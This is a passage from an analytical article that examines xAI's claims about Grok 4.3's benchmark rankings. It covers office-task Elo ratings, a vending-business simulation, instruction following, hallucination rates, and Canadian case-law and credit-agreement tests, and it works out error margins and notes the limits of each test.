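| Grok 4.20 (April revision) | 1179 | 86% |

These are predictions from the ratings, not counts of actual comparisons. The ratings have error ranges of about 25 points either way for Grok 4.3 and a little over 30 for GPT-5.5. With both errors combined, Grok 4.3's expected win rate against GPT-5.5 is between 14% and 21%. Even at the top of that range, Grok 4.3 would be well behind GPT-5.5 on office work.

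Grok 4.3's rank was also unremarkable. On 3 June, Artificial Analysis ranked it 25th, with a slightly lower rating of 1495. The list includes each reasoning setting separately, but even counting each model once, 16 were ahead of it. They included Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M2.7, all from Chinese developers. MiniMax-M2.7 was only 10 points ahead, well within the error range.

One weakness of this test is that a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judges the work. It may score polished files above correct ones, or give higher scores to work that resembles its own. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 186 points below Grok 4.3 on the same leaderboard, which is some evidence against favouritism towards Google. A bias towards good presentation is harder to rule out, and it could have helped or hurt Grok 4.3.

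The June leaderboard also has separate ratings for each level of reasoning effort. Grok 4.3 had 1495 at high effort, 1310 at medium, 1124 at low and 1300 with reasoning switched off. Oddly, low effort was 176 points worse than no reasoning, a difference far too large for the error ranges to explain. By the Elo formula, the model at low effort would beat itself at high effort only about 11% of the time.

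At low reasoning effort, the default on Amazon Bedrock, Grok 4.3 rated below the older Grok 4.20 (1169) on office tasks. Customers could probably get better work from it by setting reasoning to high or turning it off.

### The vending machine business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses autonomously, reported that Grok 4.3 had "narcolepsy problems", "preferring to sleep for multiple days in a row over taking actions", as The Decoder quoted it. Sleeping here means letting simulated days pass without ordering stock, changing prices or answering email.

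The test was probably Vending-Bench 2, the company's main simulation of this kind. A model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, which involves finding suppliers, negotiating with them, setting prices and restocking. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers try to cheat the model, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn roughly $63,000.

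*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the rules, explains why sleep is costly. The model starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses the fee for ten days. A model that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days and go bankrupt before the end of the year. A few days of sleep cost only a few dollars in fees, but the model loses more in sales, because an empty machine earns nothing and a new order takes time to arrive.

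The Decoder did not give a final balance for Grok 4.3, so the remark identifies a kind of failure but not how much money the failure cost or how many runs it affected. Other models are also a long way from the human estimate. AI Engineer (2026), which organised a conference where Andon Labs spoke, reproduced a chart from the talk. Claude Opus 4.7 finished with the most money, ahead of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, on a scale that ended at $10,000. Grok 4.3 was not among the four models shown.

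Other evidence on long tasks is mixed. Grok 4.3 did not improve on Grok 4.20's Terminal-Bench Hard score, and Vals AI found it weak at general coding, but its large gain on GDPval-AA shows that it can complete a job with many steps and deliver something usable. Its trouble in the vending business may be less a lack of skill at individual steps than a failure to recognize each day that there is work to do.

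### Scripted support and open-ended work

τ²-Bench Telecom tests whether a model can carry out a known procedure through another party. The policy describes the steps, the customer reports what happens, and a single final state counts as success. This is real and useful work. Much of customer support consists of it, and a company that wants to automate calls about lost service has better evidence in Grok 4.3's 98% than in any Elo rating for slide decks.

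Even for support, though, the simulated customer is unusually cooperative. It is told to carry out one action at a time, use a tool only when the agent asks, and never make up what the phone shows. Real customers sometimes press the wrong button and report that it worked. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the test also doesn't explicitly model the gap in knowledge between an expert and a novice. A good support worker finds out what the caller believes about the phone and adapts the explanation. A real phone company also has many more customers, phone lines and policies than the test, which has four customers, nine lines and one short set of policies, and some of the real company's policies contradict one another.

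Office tasks and the vending business have no such script. A GDPval-AA assignment may call for a budget or a legal memo, and two very different files can both be good. The model has to decide what a good result would look like before it can produce one. That leaves more room for the best models to outperform the others, but it makes the scoring less certain because somebody has to judge the result. The vending test is scored by money, so it needs no judge, but it is less varied because every run involves the same small business.

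Tool-calling and office-work tests can rank models in opposite orders. JT-35B-Flash ranked first on τ²-Bench Telecom, and GLM-4.7-Flash also ranked above Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. But on the June GDPval-AA leaderboard, JT-35B-Flash was rated only 1076 and GLM-4.7-Flash 837. By the Elo formula, Grok 4.3 would produce better office work than JT-35B-Flash about 92% of the time, and better than GLM-4.7-Flash about 98% of the time.

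The benchmarks also differ in length. According to a slide from Andon Labs's talk, a typical τ²-Bench task takes about 10 turns and Vending-Bench 2 takes about 2,000. Suppose a model completes 97.7% of 10-turn tasks and any serious error ends the run. Its chance of getting through 2,000 turns, or 200 such tasks in a row, would be 0.977^200, or about 1%. This exaggerates the danger, because a business can usually recover from an error such as a bad order. But it shows how a small error rate can matter much more in a job that runs for months than in one support call.

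In a support conversation, the agent also has to respond each time the customer says something, so it can't go idle for three days. In the vending business, nobody complains when the model fails to order more stock. A company that plans to use Grok 4.3 for unattended work, such as watching inventory or following up on unpaid invoices, would need to test whether it acts without being asked, because τ²-Bench Telecom can't measure that.

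## Did Grok 4.3 lead in instruction following and have the lowest hallucination rate?

Grok 4.3 ranks first on IFBench, the test behind xAI's instruction-following claim, but only at medium reasoning effort and by 0.4 percentage points. At high effort it scored 81%, the same as Grok 4.20. Grok 4.3 did not have the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. Its rate was 25%, compared with 17% for the older Grok 4.20.

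### How IFBench works

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench because an earlier test, IFEval, had become too easy. IFEval has only 25 kinds of constraint, and even some very small models score above 80% on it. The researchers, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, suspected that models had learned those 25 kinds rather than how to follow instructions in general. They wrote 58 new kinds for IFBench, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the strongest models at the time, scored below 50%.

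Most IFBench prompts combine a request from a real chatbot conversation with one or two constraints on the answer. One constraint requires the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next. For a request about storing apples, an acceptable answer could begin "Keep them somewhere cool. Cool air slows ripening." A short program can split the answer into sentences and compare the words, so the test doesn't need an LLM judge. An answer passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench*.

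Some of the constraints resemble real work, such as filling in a fixed template or producing a comma-separated table. Others are closer to word games, such as using only words whose length is a prime number. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints can seem contrived, because they chose only those that a program can check. A company is more likely to tell a chatbot to stay polite or to avoid giving legal advice, neither of which IFBench tests.

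IFBench also doesn't test whether the answer is any good. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a small model, Tülu 3, by rewarding it for satisfying constraints different from those in the test. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In an extreme case, a model trained this way was asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices and told to include certain keywords. It printed the keywords over and over and never mentioned the flowers. Adding a second reward for overall quality prevented most of the damage but gave up much of the gain on IFBench.

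There is no evidence that xAI overtrained Grok 4.3 in this way. But targeted training can raise an IFBench score considerably, and a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence of which one writes more useful answers.

### A lead of six answers

Artificial Analysis runs each of 294 IFBench questions five times, which gives 1,470 answers per model. The top three scores below come from its *IFBench Benchmark*. The scores without reasoning come from Dataconomy and Design for Online's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Non-reasoning)* (2026), two sites that copy the company's data.

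| Model | Reasoning | IFBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Medium | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 (March) | On | 82.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | – | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | High | 81.3% |
| Grok 4.20 (April revision) | On | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.20 (March) | Off | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | Off | 47.6% |

The lead of 0.4 points amounts to about six answers out of 1,470. Grok 4.3's score has a standard error of 1.0 to 2.2 points, depending on how much its answers vary between runs, so the top three are tied. The two-point difference between Grok 4.3's medium and high settings could also be luck, so it is no reason to prefer medium effort.

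Whether xAI's claim was true on 5 May depends on which entries count. Artificial Analysis's launch report listed only the high-effort score for Grok 4.3, 81%, and it is unclear whether Artificial Analysis had tested medium effort by then. If it hadn't, xAI held first place with the March version of Grok 4.20 rather than with Grok 4.3. A chart that showed only the latest version of each model would still have put Grok 4.3 above Grok 4.20, by a tenth of a point. MiniMax-M3, the closest rival from another developer, may not have been on the list yet, since the earliest known copy of the list with these scores dates from June.

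The same three entries still led the list in November, after many stronger models had come out. Artificial Analysis has probably tested few new models on IFBench since dropping it from the Intelligence Index, so Grok 4.3's continued first place is weak evidence that it follows instructions better than current models.

Turning reasoning on or off affects the results far more than choosing between the two Groks. Without reasoning, Grok 4.3 fails more than half of the prompts. Reasoning likely helps because the model can draft an answer, count its words or sentences, and correct it before responding. A business that needs output in a strict format is better off keeping reasoning on.

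### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience tests whether a model can recall facts and whether it recognizes when it can't. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). All four authors work at Artificial Analysis. They used an automated agent to write questions from authoritative publications, remove ambiguous ones and keep those that were hard for leading models. The model under test has no web search or documents, and it is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

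One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct because it lacks the required precision, and 28.0 is incorrect. A reply that the model can't be certain without checking a table counts as not attempted. A grading model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the answers into these four classes. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human graders more closely than the other models they tried.

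Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct, i the incorrect and a the questions not attempted. The test has three main measures:

- Accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining. The index is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets 0.

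Grok 4.3 answered 35% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 25%, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). The hallucination rate is the share of the other 65% of questions that it answered wrongly, so wrong answers made up 0.25 × 65%, or about 16% of the total. Subtracting 16 from 35 gives about 19, close to the published index of 18. The difference is due to rounding, since an accuracy of 34.6% and a hallucination rate of 25.4%, for example, would give 18.0.

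Out of 6,000 questions, that is roughly 2,100 correct answers, 975 wrong ones and 2,925 that Grok 4.3 declined or got partially right.

DeepLearning.AI's article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* defines the hallucination rate differently, as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but that definition doesn't fit these figures. If 25% of all responses had been wrong, the index would be 35 − 25 = 10. If "total answers" means only the questions the model attempted, about 12% of responses would have been wrong and the index would be about 23. Of the answers that were either fully right or wrong, 16 out of 51 were wrong, or nearly a third, so the 25% is not the chance that any given answer is false.

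### Whether Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate

xAI had held the record, but with the previous model. In March, Grok 4.20 achieved a non-hallucination rate of 78%, which The Decoder reported as the best that Artificial Analysis had measured. The non-hallucination rate is 100% minus the hallucination rate, so this is a hallucination rate of 22%. The April revision lowered it to 17%.

Grok 4.3 then raised it to 25%, and on release day Artificial Analysis put the new model level with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The leaderboard from shortly before the release, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, lists these lowest rates:

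| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (April revision) | 17% |
| Grok 4.20 (March) | 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 25% |

Grok 4.3's rate comes from roughly 3,900 questions, so its standard error is about 0.7 points. The rate is 8 points worse than the April revision's, a gap far too large to be chance. The claim, repeated by The Tech Outlook, that Grok 4.3 had "the lowest hallucination rate on the market" was therefore false on the day the model came out.

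xAI's narrower June claim, about "major frontier labs", probably leaves out both Grok 4.20 and Xiaomi. But Anthropic is a major frontier lab by any definition, and in March Artificial Analysis listed its small Claude 4.5 Haiku, without reasoning, at 25%. Grok 4.3 was at best tied with it. The claim works if xAI compared only the labs' flagship models, several of which had much higher rates.

The same March list showed a hallucination rate of 0% for two older Claude Opus models, almost certainly because data was missing. Jackson and colleagues had reported 36% accuracy and an index of 4.8 for one of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, which implies a rate of about 49%.

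Jiang and four AWS employees went further in their blog post, writing that Grok 4.3 ranked first on the Omniscience benchmark itself. That is wrong on the benchmark's main measure, its index, where Grok 4.3 scored 18, below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33), Claude Opus 4.7 (26) and GPT-5.5 (20).

### More right answers and more wrong ones

Compared with the April revision of Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 gave roughly two more correct answers for each additional wrong one. Its accuracy rose by 8 points and its non-hallucination rate fell by 8 points, but the two percentages have different bases. Accuracy counts all 6,000 questions, so 8 points means about 480 more correct answers. The non-hallucination rate counts only the questions that the model didn't get right. Wrong answers rose by about 230, from about 745 to 975. Grok 4.3's index rose by about 4 points.

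The table below shows the same calculation for other models. Artificial Analysis published all the accuracy figures except Grok 4.20's, which is Grok 4.3's minus 8 points. The share of wrong answers is calculated from accuracy and the hallucination rate for the Grok models, and from accuracy and the index for Gemini and GPT-5.5. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partially correct | Hallucination rate | Index | Share of full answers that were wrong |
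|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | About 0 | 50% |
| Grok 4.20 (April revision) | 27% | 12% | 61% | 17% | About 15 | 31% |
| Grok 4.3 | 35% | 16% | 49% | 25% | 18 | 32% |
| Grok 4.5 | 52% | 26% | 22% | 54% | 26 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | About 49% | 33 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | About 86% | 20 | 39% |

Grok 4.20 declined to answer far more often than Grok 4. It also answered fewer questions correctly, but the answers it did give were much more reliable. Grok 4.3 and then Grok 4.5, which xAI released in July, declined less often, but their answers stayed about as reliable as Grok 4.20's. The hallucination rate rose from 17% for Grok 4.20 to 25% for Grok 4.3 and 54% for Grok 4.5, while the share of full answers that were wrong stayed at about one in three.

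The hallucination rate can rise this way because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to decline. Artificial Analysis observed that larger models commonly have more knowledge but are also more confident, and Musk has said Grok 4.5 is three times the size of its predecessor. Grok 4.5 scores clearly higher on the index, even though its hallucination rate is more than twice Grok 4.3's.

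In the index, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which is too lenient for many uses. For example, the harm from a wrong drug dose can far outweigh the time saved by a right one. If a wrong answer subtracts k times what a right answer adds, Grok 4.3 scores 35 − 16.25k and Grok 4.20 scores about 27 − 12.4k, so Grok 4.20 is the better choice only if k is above roughly 2.1. At that value, both models score about 1, barely better than the 0 a model would get by declining every question. A user for whom errors are harmful enough to favour Grok 4.20 would therefore do best to rely on neither model's memory for questions this hard.

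GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher index than Grok 4.3, but that lead disappears if the penalty for a wrong answer is even slightly larger than the reward for a right one. Its share of right answers was 22 points higher than Grok 4.3's, and its share of wrong answers was 21 points higher. xAI therefore has a good case for Grok 4.3 over GPT-5.5, and a better one than its claim to first place. Its case against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is weaker, because Gemini got 20 points more right and only about 6 points more wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer would have to be around 3.5 times the reward for a right one before Grok 4.3 came out ahead of Gemini.

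### What a low hallucination rate is good for

A low hallucination rate is most useful when the model can look things up. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model that knows little but recognizes its limits may suit work with search tools, because it can hand them the questions it can't answer. Grok 4.3 fits that description better than GPT-5.5. However, AA-Omniscience gives the model no tools, so the benchmark can't show whether Grok 4.3 searches when it is unsure or reads the results correctly. It also doesn't test whether a model invents a clause when summarizing a contract, which is a more likely danger in the law and finance work that xAI advertises.

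A low hallucination rate can also mean that a model hardly answers anything. On a later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, from a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model gets a rate that low by declining almost every question it doesn't know the answer to, and a tiny model knows few of the answers. Jackson and colleagues point out a similar weakness in the index. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth of the 36 they tested, because only three scored above zero. However, even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

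Training on the test questions is less of a worry here than on IFBench, because Artificial Analysis published only 600 of the 6,000. In October it replaced them with a new set of 3,000. 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private parts, differing by an average of 0.2 index points.

Scores on the new question set aren't directly comparable with Grok 4.3's, but the new set is harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon also has the highest index, 54. Its index and hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so about one in 13 of its full answers was false, compared with one in three for Grok 4.3.

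## Did Grok 4.3 rank first in case law?

Yes, Grok 4.3 ranked first on CaseLaw v2, Vals AI's test of questions about Canadian court decisions, with a score of 79.31%. GPT-5.1 came second, 5.9 points behind, and the test is short enough that luck could explain a gap of that size. Claude Opus 4.7 was 11 points behind Grok 4.3, and GPT-5.5 was 13 behind. xAI advertised the first place on 5 May 2026, one day after the last update to the table. Vals AI has since retired the test, so later models were never ranked against Grok 4.3 on it.

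### How CaseLaw v2 works

Case law is the body of past court decisions that lawyers and judges rely on in new disputes. For example, a family lawyer might look up how much child support courts have ordered from parents in similar circumstances. Vals AI built its case law test with Jurisage, a legal technology startup that supplied the decisions. Each question comes with one or more of these decisions, and the model has to answer from them.

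Some questions concern a single decision, and others require the model to compare several. Vals AI's *CaseLaw* lists the skills involved: picking out the most important cases for a query, combining documents, giving multi-part answers, doing calculations, reading tables, ordering events and understanding legal terms.

An earlier version covered family and criminal law, with decisions of about 20,000 to 30,000 tokens each. It had become too easy, with xAI's Grok 3 Beta achieving the best score of 88.1%, so Vals AI wrote harder questions about more recent decisions and released them as version 2 on 18 August 2025.

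Version 2 has 300 validation questions and 104 test questions, all private. Vals AI bases its published scores only on the test questions and licenses private validation sets to companies for their own testing. A developer with a licence could train a model on questions very similar to those in the test. There is no evidence that xAI did so.

The decisions date from after the models' training data ended, according to Vals AI. That may not be true of Grok 4.3, which came out eight months after the test. But a model trained on a decision would gain little, because the test supplies the decision's text.

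An LLM judge marks the answers. In November 2025 Vals AI replaced the original judge, GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-5.1, and in February 2026 it began running the test several times per model to reduce error. Scores from before these changes are not comparable with later ones. Vals AI's *Updates* (2025) reported that GPT-4.1 led with 78.1% when the test came out, but in the final table it had 69.88%. Grok 4 fell from 76.2%, the score given in Vals AI's *Grok 4*, to 65.81%. Grok 4.3 led GPT-4.1 by more than nine points in the final table, but the lead looks like one point if Grok 4.3 is compared with GPT-4.1's original score.

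The new judge, GPT-5.1, also ranked second, so it graded its own answers. Any bias towards them would have made Grok 4.3's lead look smaller than it was, so the possibility of such bias is no reason to doubt Grok 4.3's first place.

### A sentencing decision as a test question

Vals AI has published only outlines of the questions in version 2, such as which of several cases are the most relevant precedents for a given situation. *CaseLaw Benchmark*, its report on the first version, includes a complete example. It concerns *R. v. Jones*, a 2024 Ontario decision about a man who carried a handgun while under a weapons ban and also possessed narcotics.

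The model had to find what the court considered mitigating factors, meaning reasons for a lighter punishment, and answer only with excerpts from the decision. The answer key contains two passages. One is a long paragraph in which the court mentions Jones's remorse, his family's support, his deprived upbringing and his decision not to contest the trial, which saved court time. The other is a single sentence in which the court counts the harsh conditions of his detention in his favour. Models generally found the paragraph, but only some also found the sentence.

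Vals AI also prints one model's answer, which was marked incorrect. It contains both passages from the answer key and adds a third. In that passage, the court notes that Jones had to wait in detention for a background report through no fault of his own, and accepts the delay as another mitigating factor.

The answer therefore looks better than the key, because the question was what the court considered mitigating, and the court explicitly included the delay. Vals AI acknowledges that some models gave better answers than the human-written key, but a model can lose marks for being thorough when the key has such gaps. Because the questions in version 2 are private, outsiders can't check how many of its answer keys have the same problem.

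### The final table

Vals AI tested 54 models, and ran Grok 4.3 at high reasoning effort. These are the top five and some other notable entries:

| Rank | Model | Score | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok 4.3 | 79.31% | 43 seconds |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 73.42% | 24 seconds |
| 3 | GPT-4.1 | 69.88% | 7 seconds |
| 4 | GPT-5 Mini | 68.49% | 43 seconds |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.38% | 18 seconds |
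| 7 | GPT-5.5 | 66.24% | 25 seconds |
| 9 | Grok 4 | 65.81% | 32 seconds |
| 12 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.84% | 57 seconds |
| 38 | Grok 4.20 | 54.45% | 11 seconds |

Grok 4.3 was also cheap to run. It used about 37,000 tokens per question, which cost between 5 and 9 cents at xAI's list prices, depending on how many were output tokens. GPT-5.5 used about as many, which cost at least 18 cents.

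Surprisingly, xAI's previous model, Grok 4.20, scored lower than Grok 4 and even lower than a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had 59.70%. Grok 4.3 scored 25 points higher than Grok 4.20, although the two models were only four points apart on the Intelligence Index.

### How much of the lead could be luck

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population. For CaseLaw v2, that population would be all the similar questions a lawyer might ask about recent Canadian decisions.

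With 104 questions, the standard error is about 4.0 points for Grok 4.3 and 4.3 points for GPT-5.1. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(4.0² + 4.3²), or 5.9 points, the same size as the lead. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

But both models answered the same questions, so some of the luck cancels out. The comparison depends on how often one model was right and the other wrong.

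A lead of 5.9 points on 104 questions is about six questions. If the models disagreed on only eight questions, Grok 4.3 would have been right on seven and GPT-5.1 on one. Two equally good models would split eight disagreements at least that unevenly about 7% of the time. If they disagreed on 30, the split would have been 18 to 12, and equally good models would produce one at least that uneven 36% of the time. The published table has only total scores, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

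Running the test several times doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because questions that happen to suit Grok 4.3 suit it in every run. Vals AI's error figures for CaseLaw leave it out. For tests that it runs once, the company follows Miller in calculating the standard error from the variation between questions. For CaseLaw and the mathematics test AIME, it uses the variation between runs. If a model scored 78%, 79% and 81% in three runs, this method would give a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. A model that gave the same answers in every run would have a standard error of zero, even on a test with ten questions.

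The lead may still be more solid than the calculation with 104 questions implies. Allowing for rounding, all 54 scores in the table are multiples of 1/933. Grok 4.3 scored 740/933 and GPT-5.1 scored 685/933. Since 933 is 3 × 311, Vals AI probably ran the test three times and gave 311 marks in each run. It may have added questions without updating its description, which still credits GPT-5.1 with the highest accuracy. Or the judge may give about three marks for each of the 104 questions, which would make about 312.

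The table below shows Grok 4.3's leads under both assumptions, treating the results as independent. A lead of two standard errors or more is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Compared with | Lead in points | Standard errors if n = 104 | Standard errors if n = 311 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
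| Grok 4.20 | 24.9 | 3.9 | 6.8 |

If the 311 marks are parts of 104 questions, the right figure lies somewhere between the two columns, because a model that misreads a decision will probably lose several marks at once. The models answered the same questions and tend to do badly on the same ones, so accounting for this would probably make the leads look stronger. But the top scorer among 54 models has usually had some luck, so Grok 4.3 would probably score a little lower on new questions.

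Grok 4.3 was therefore very likely better at this test than GPT-5.5 and almost certainly better than Grok 4.20. It was probably better than GPT-5.1 too, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm that.

### Why GPT-4.1 came third

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and doesn't reason before it answers. It still beat GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, all later and generally stronger OpenAI models, while taking seven seconds per question. It had also ranked first under the old judge, so the switch to GPT-5.1 as judge can't explain its success.

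Working longer on a question didn't reliably help other models either. Gemini 3 Flash took more than four minutes on average and scored 55.84%. GPT-5.4, which Vals AI ran at an extra-high reasoning setting, scored 63.77%.

Vals AI presents CaseLaw v2 as a test of legal reasoning, but these results suggest that much of the score depends on the narrower skills of finding every relevant passage, sticking to the supplied text and answering in the required form. Vals AI found that models commonly identified only some of the relevant passages and fell back on general knowledge despite instructions not to, so a model that knows a lot of law can still lose marks.

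This skill is useful when a lawyer wants the exact sentences on one point from a 60-page decision, without a paraphrase or an opinion. Grok 4.3's score is good evidence that it can do this well compared with its rivals, but much weaker evidence that it would give better legal advice than GPT-5.5 or build a better argument. Even on this task, it missed about one mark in five, so a lawyer would still need to read the decision.

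### A saturated test with a top score below 80%

Vals AI no longer runs CaseLaw v2 on new models because, according to its archive notice, "performance on this benchmark has saturated". That description is odd, since the best model scored 79% and Vals AI wrote in its takeaways from the same results that there was "still significant room for improvement".

The two statements are easier to reconcile if saturation means that the test no longer separates good models. The models ranked 4th to 20th were all within 6.5 points of each other, which is roughly one standard error of the difference between two scores on 104 questions. The scores had also stopped tracking general progress, as GPT-4.1's third place shows. Such a test is of little use to a company that wants to measure whether new models are improving.

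The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%. If one answer key in ten had a gap like the one in the Jones example, a perfect model might score only about 90%, and Grok 4.3 would be closer to that maximum than it appears. Vals AI hasn't published an estimate of how many keys are faulty.

Still, Grok 4.3's result suggests the test was not saturated. The model scored well above nearly every other model and 25 points above its predecessor, so the test could still tell some models apart. A useful further check would have been whether the next models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI matched that score or stayed in the 60s.

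The archived table contains none of them. Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May and xAI's Grok 4.5 in July, both too late to be included. When xAI repeated its case-law claim in mid-June, it cited a ranking that had stopped six weeks earlier. Vals AI no longer includes the case-law result in Grok 4.3's current rankings. Its profile of the model now lists the best result as 32nd out of 151 on LegalBench.

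### What the test leaves out

CaseLaw v2 doesn't test whether a model can find the right cases. AWS recommends Grok 4.3 for "case law research", but that research usually starts with a search through thousands of decisions, which Vals AI had already done for this test. A model that quotes perfectly from the documents it receives will still give a bad answer if the most important decision isn't among them.

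*CanLegalRAGBench*, a separate benchmark of Canadian case law, tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and passes them to a language model. Using realistic queries with answers annotated by experts, *CanLegalRAGBench* found that the quality of the search depended on how the system was designed. A law firm's results with Grok 4.3 would therefore depend partly on its search software, which CaseLaw v2 doesn't test.

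Vals AI now also runs *Legal Research Bench*, in which agents research questions across many areas of US law. Gemini 4 Carbon led on 5 November 2026 with 55.77%, taking an average of 52 minutes and 5.4 million tokens per task. Grok 4.3 used 43 seconds and 37,000 tokens for a CaseLaw question. Scores on the two tests aren't comparable, but the difference in time and tokens shows how small a part of legal research CaseLaw covers.

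xAI's announcement also didn't mention that all the decisions were Canadian. The ability to extract passages probably carries over to American or English judgments, which have a similar form. Knowledge of another country's courts and precedents is a different matter, and the test offers no evidence about it. Nor does it show whether a model would check that a decision is still valid. A higher court may have overturned it since, and a lawyer who cites it without checking could lose the argument even if every quotation is accurate.

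## Did Grok 4.3 rank first in corporate finance?

Grok 4.3 had the highest score on CorpFin v2, Vals AI's corporate finance test, when xAI announced the model's rankings in early May 2026. It scored 68.53% and GPT-5.5 scored 68.42%, a difference of about three answers in 2,574, so the two were effectively tied. By 12 August Grok 4.3 had fallen to eighth of 134 entries, and Claude Opus 5 led with 73.19%. All the questions in CorpFin v2 are about loan contracts, so a model can do well on the test without being able to value a company or build a financial forecast.

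### What a credit agreement contains

A credit agreement is the contract between a company and the banks or funds that lend to it. The two main types of loan in it are revolving loans and term loans. Wolters Kluwer, a legal publisher, compares a revolving loan to a credit card, because the company can borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit. A term loan is more like a mortgage, because the company receives the money all at once and repays it by a fixed date.

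Much of the contract limits what the company may do until it has repaid the money. *Corporate Finance*, a law firm's guide, lists common restrictions on new debt, investments, asset sales and dividends. Each restriction usually has exceptions, which depend on terms defined elsewhere in the contract. According to Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026), these contracts are often more than 200 pages long.

Financial analysts, lawyers and academics helped Vals AI write the questions and answers. Some questions require a single fact, such as the name of the borrower's legal counsel, while others require a calculation, such as how much debt the company could take on from the first day, or a definition from another part of the contract. A few depend on jargon. One question is whether the contract has a "Chewy Blocker", a clause that stops a subsidiary from escaping its debt obligations, but the contract is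 unlikely to use that name.

Some questions require an opinion, such as whether the contract defines the company's earnings in an unusual way. Experts could reasonably disagree, so even an excellent reader might not match the answer key every time.

### A question about dividends

One published question is "What is the Total Net Leverage Ratio limit for unlimited RPs and investments?" The expected answer is 3.25 to 1.00.

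RPs are restricted payments, mainly dividends and other payments to a company's owners. The total net leverage ratio is normally the company's debt minus its cash, divided by its yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). A company with $400 million of debt, $100 million of cash and $100 million of EBITDA has a ratio of 3.0, which is under the limit, so it can pay dividends without a fixed cap.

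"Unlimited" payments still have a limit, because agreements usually calculate the ratio as if the company had already made the payment. A $25 million dividend would cut the company's cash to $75 million and raise the ratio to exactly 3.25. To pay a larger dividend, the company would need another exception in the contract.

The model has to find the right number but doesn't have to do any of this arithmetic. Vals AI notes that a long agreement can have several similar tables, only one of which holds the answer. The agreement may also set several leverage limits. Simpson Thacher's *Leveraged Finance 101*, another law firm's handbook, distinguishes limits that a company must meet every quarter from limits that apply only when it does something, such as paying a dividend. A model that gave the quarterly limit would be wrong, even though that number appears in the right contract.

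The relevant clauses can be pages apart, too. In the software company Dynatrace's credit agreement, *Exhibit 10.11*, the limits on investments start on page 108 and the limits on restricted payments start on page 115. Vals AI's questions also use text extracted from PDFs, and the extraction makes tables and special characters harder to read.

Lenders and their lawyers do analyze credit agreements, but that is a small part of corporate finance, which also includes deciding how a company should raise money and what an acquisition is worth. xAI took the broad label from the name of the test. AWS's technical page uses a more accurate label, "credit agreement analysis".

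### Three versions of every question

The test has 858 private questions about 43 agreements, or about 20 per agreement. Vals AI also sells a separate set of 340 questions and gives out 20 more on request.

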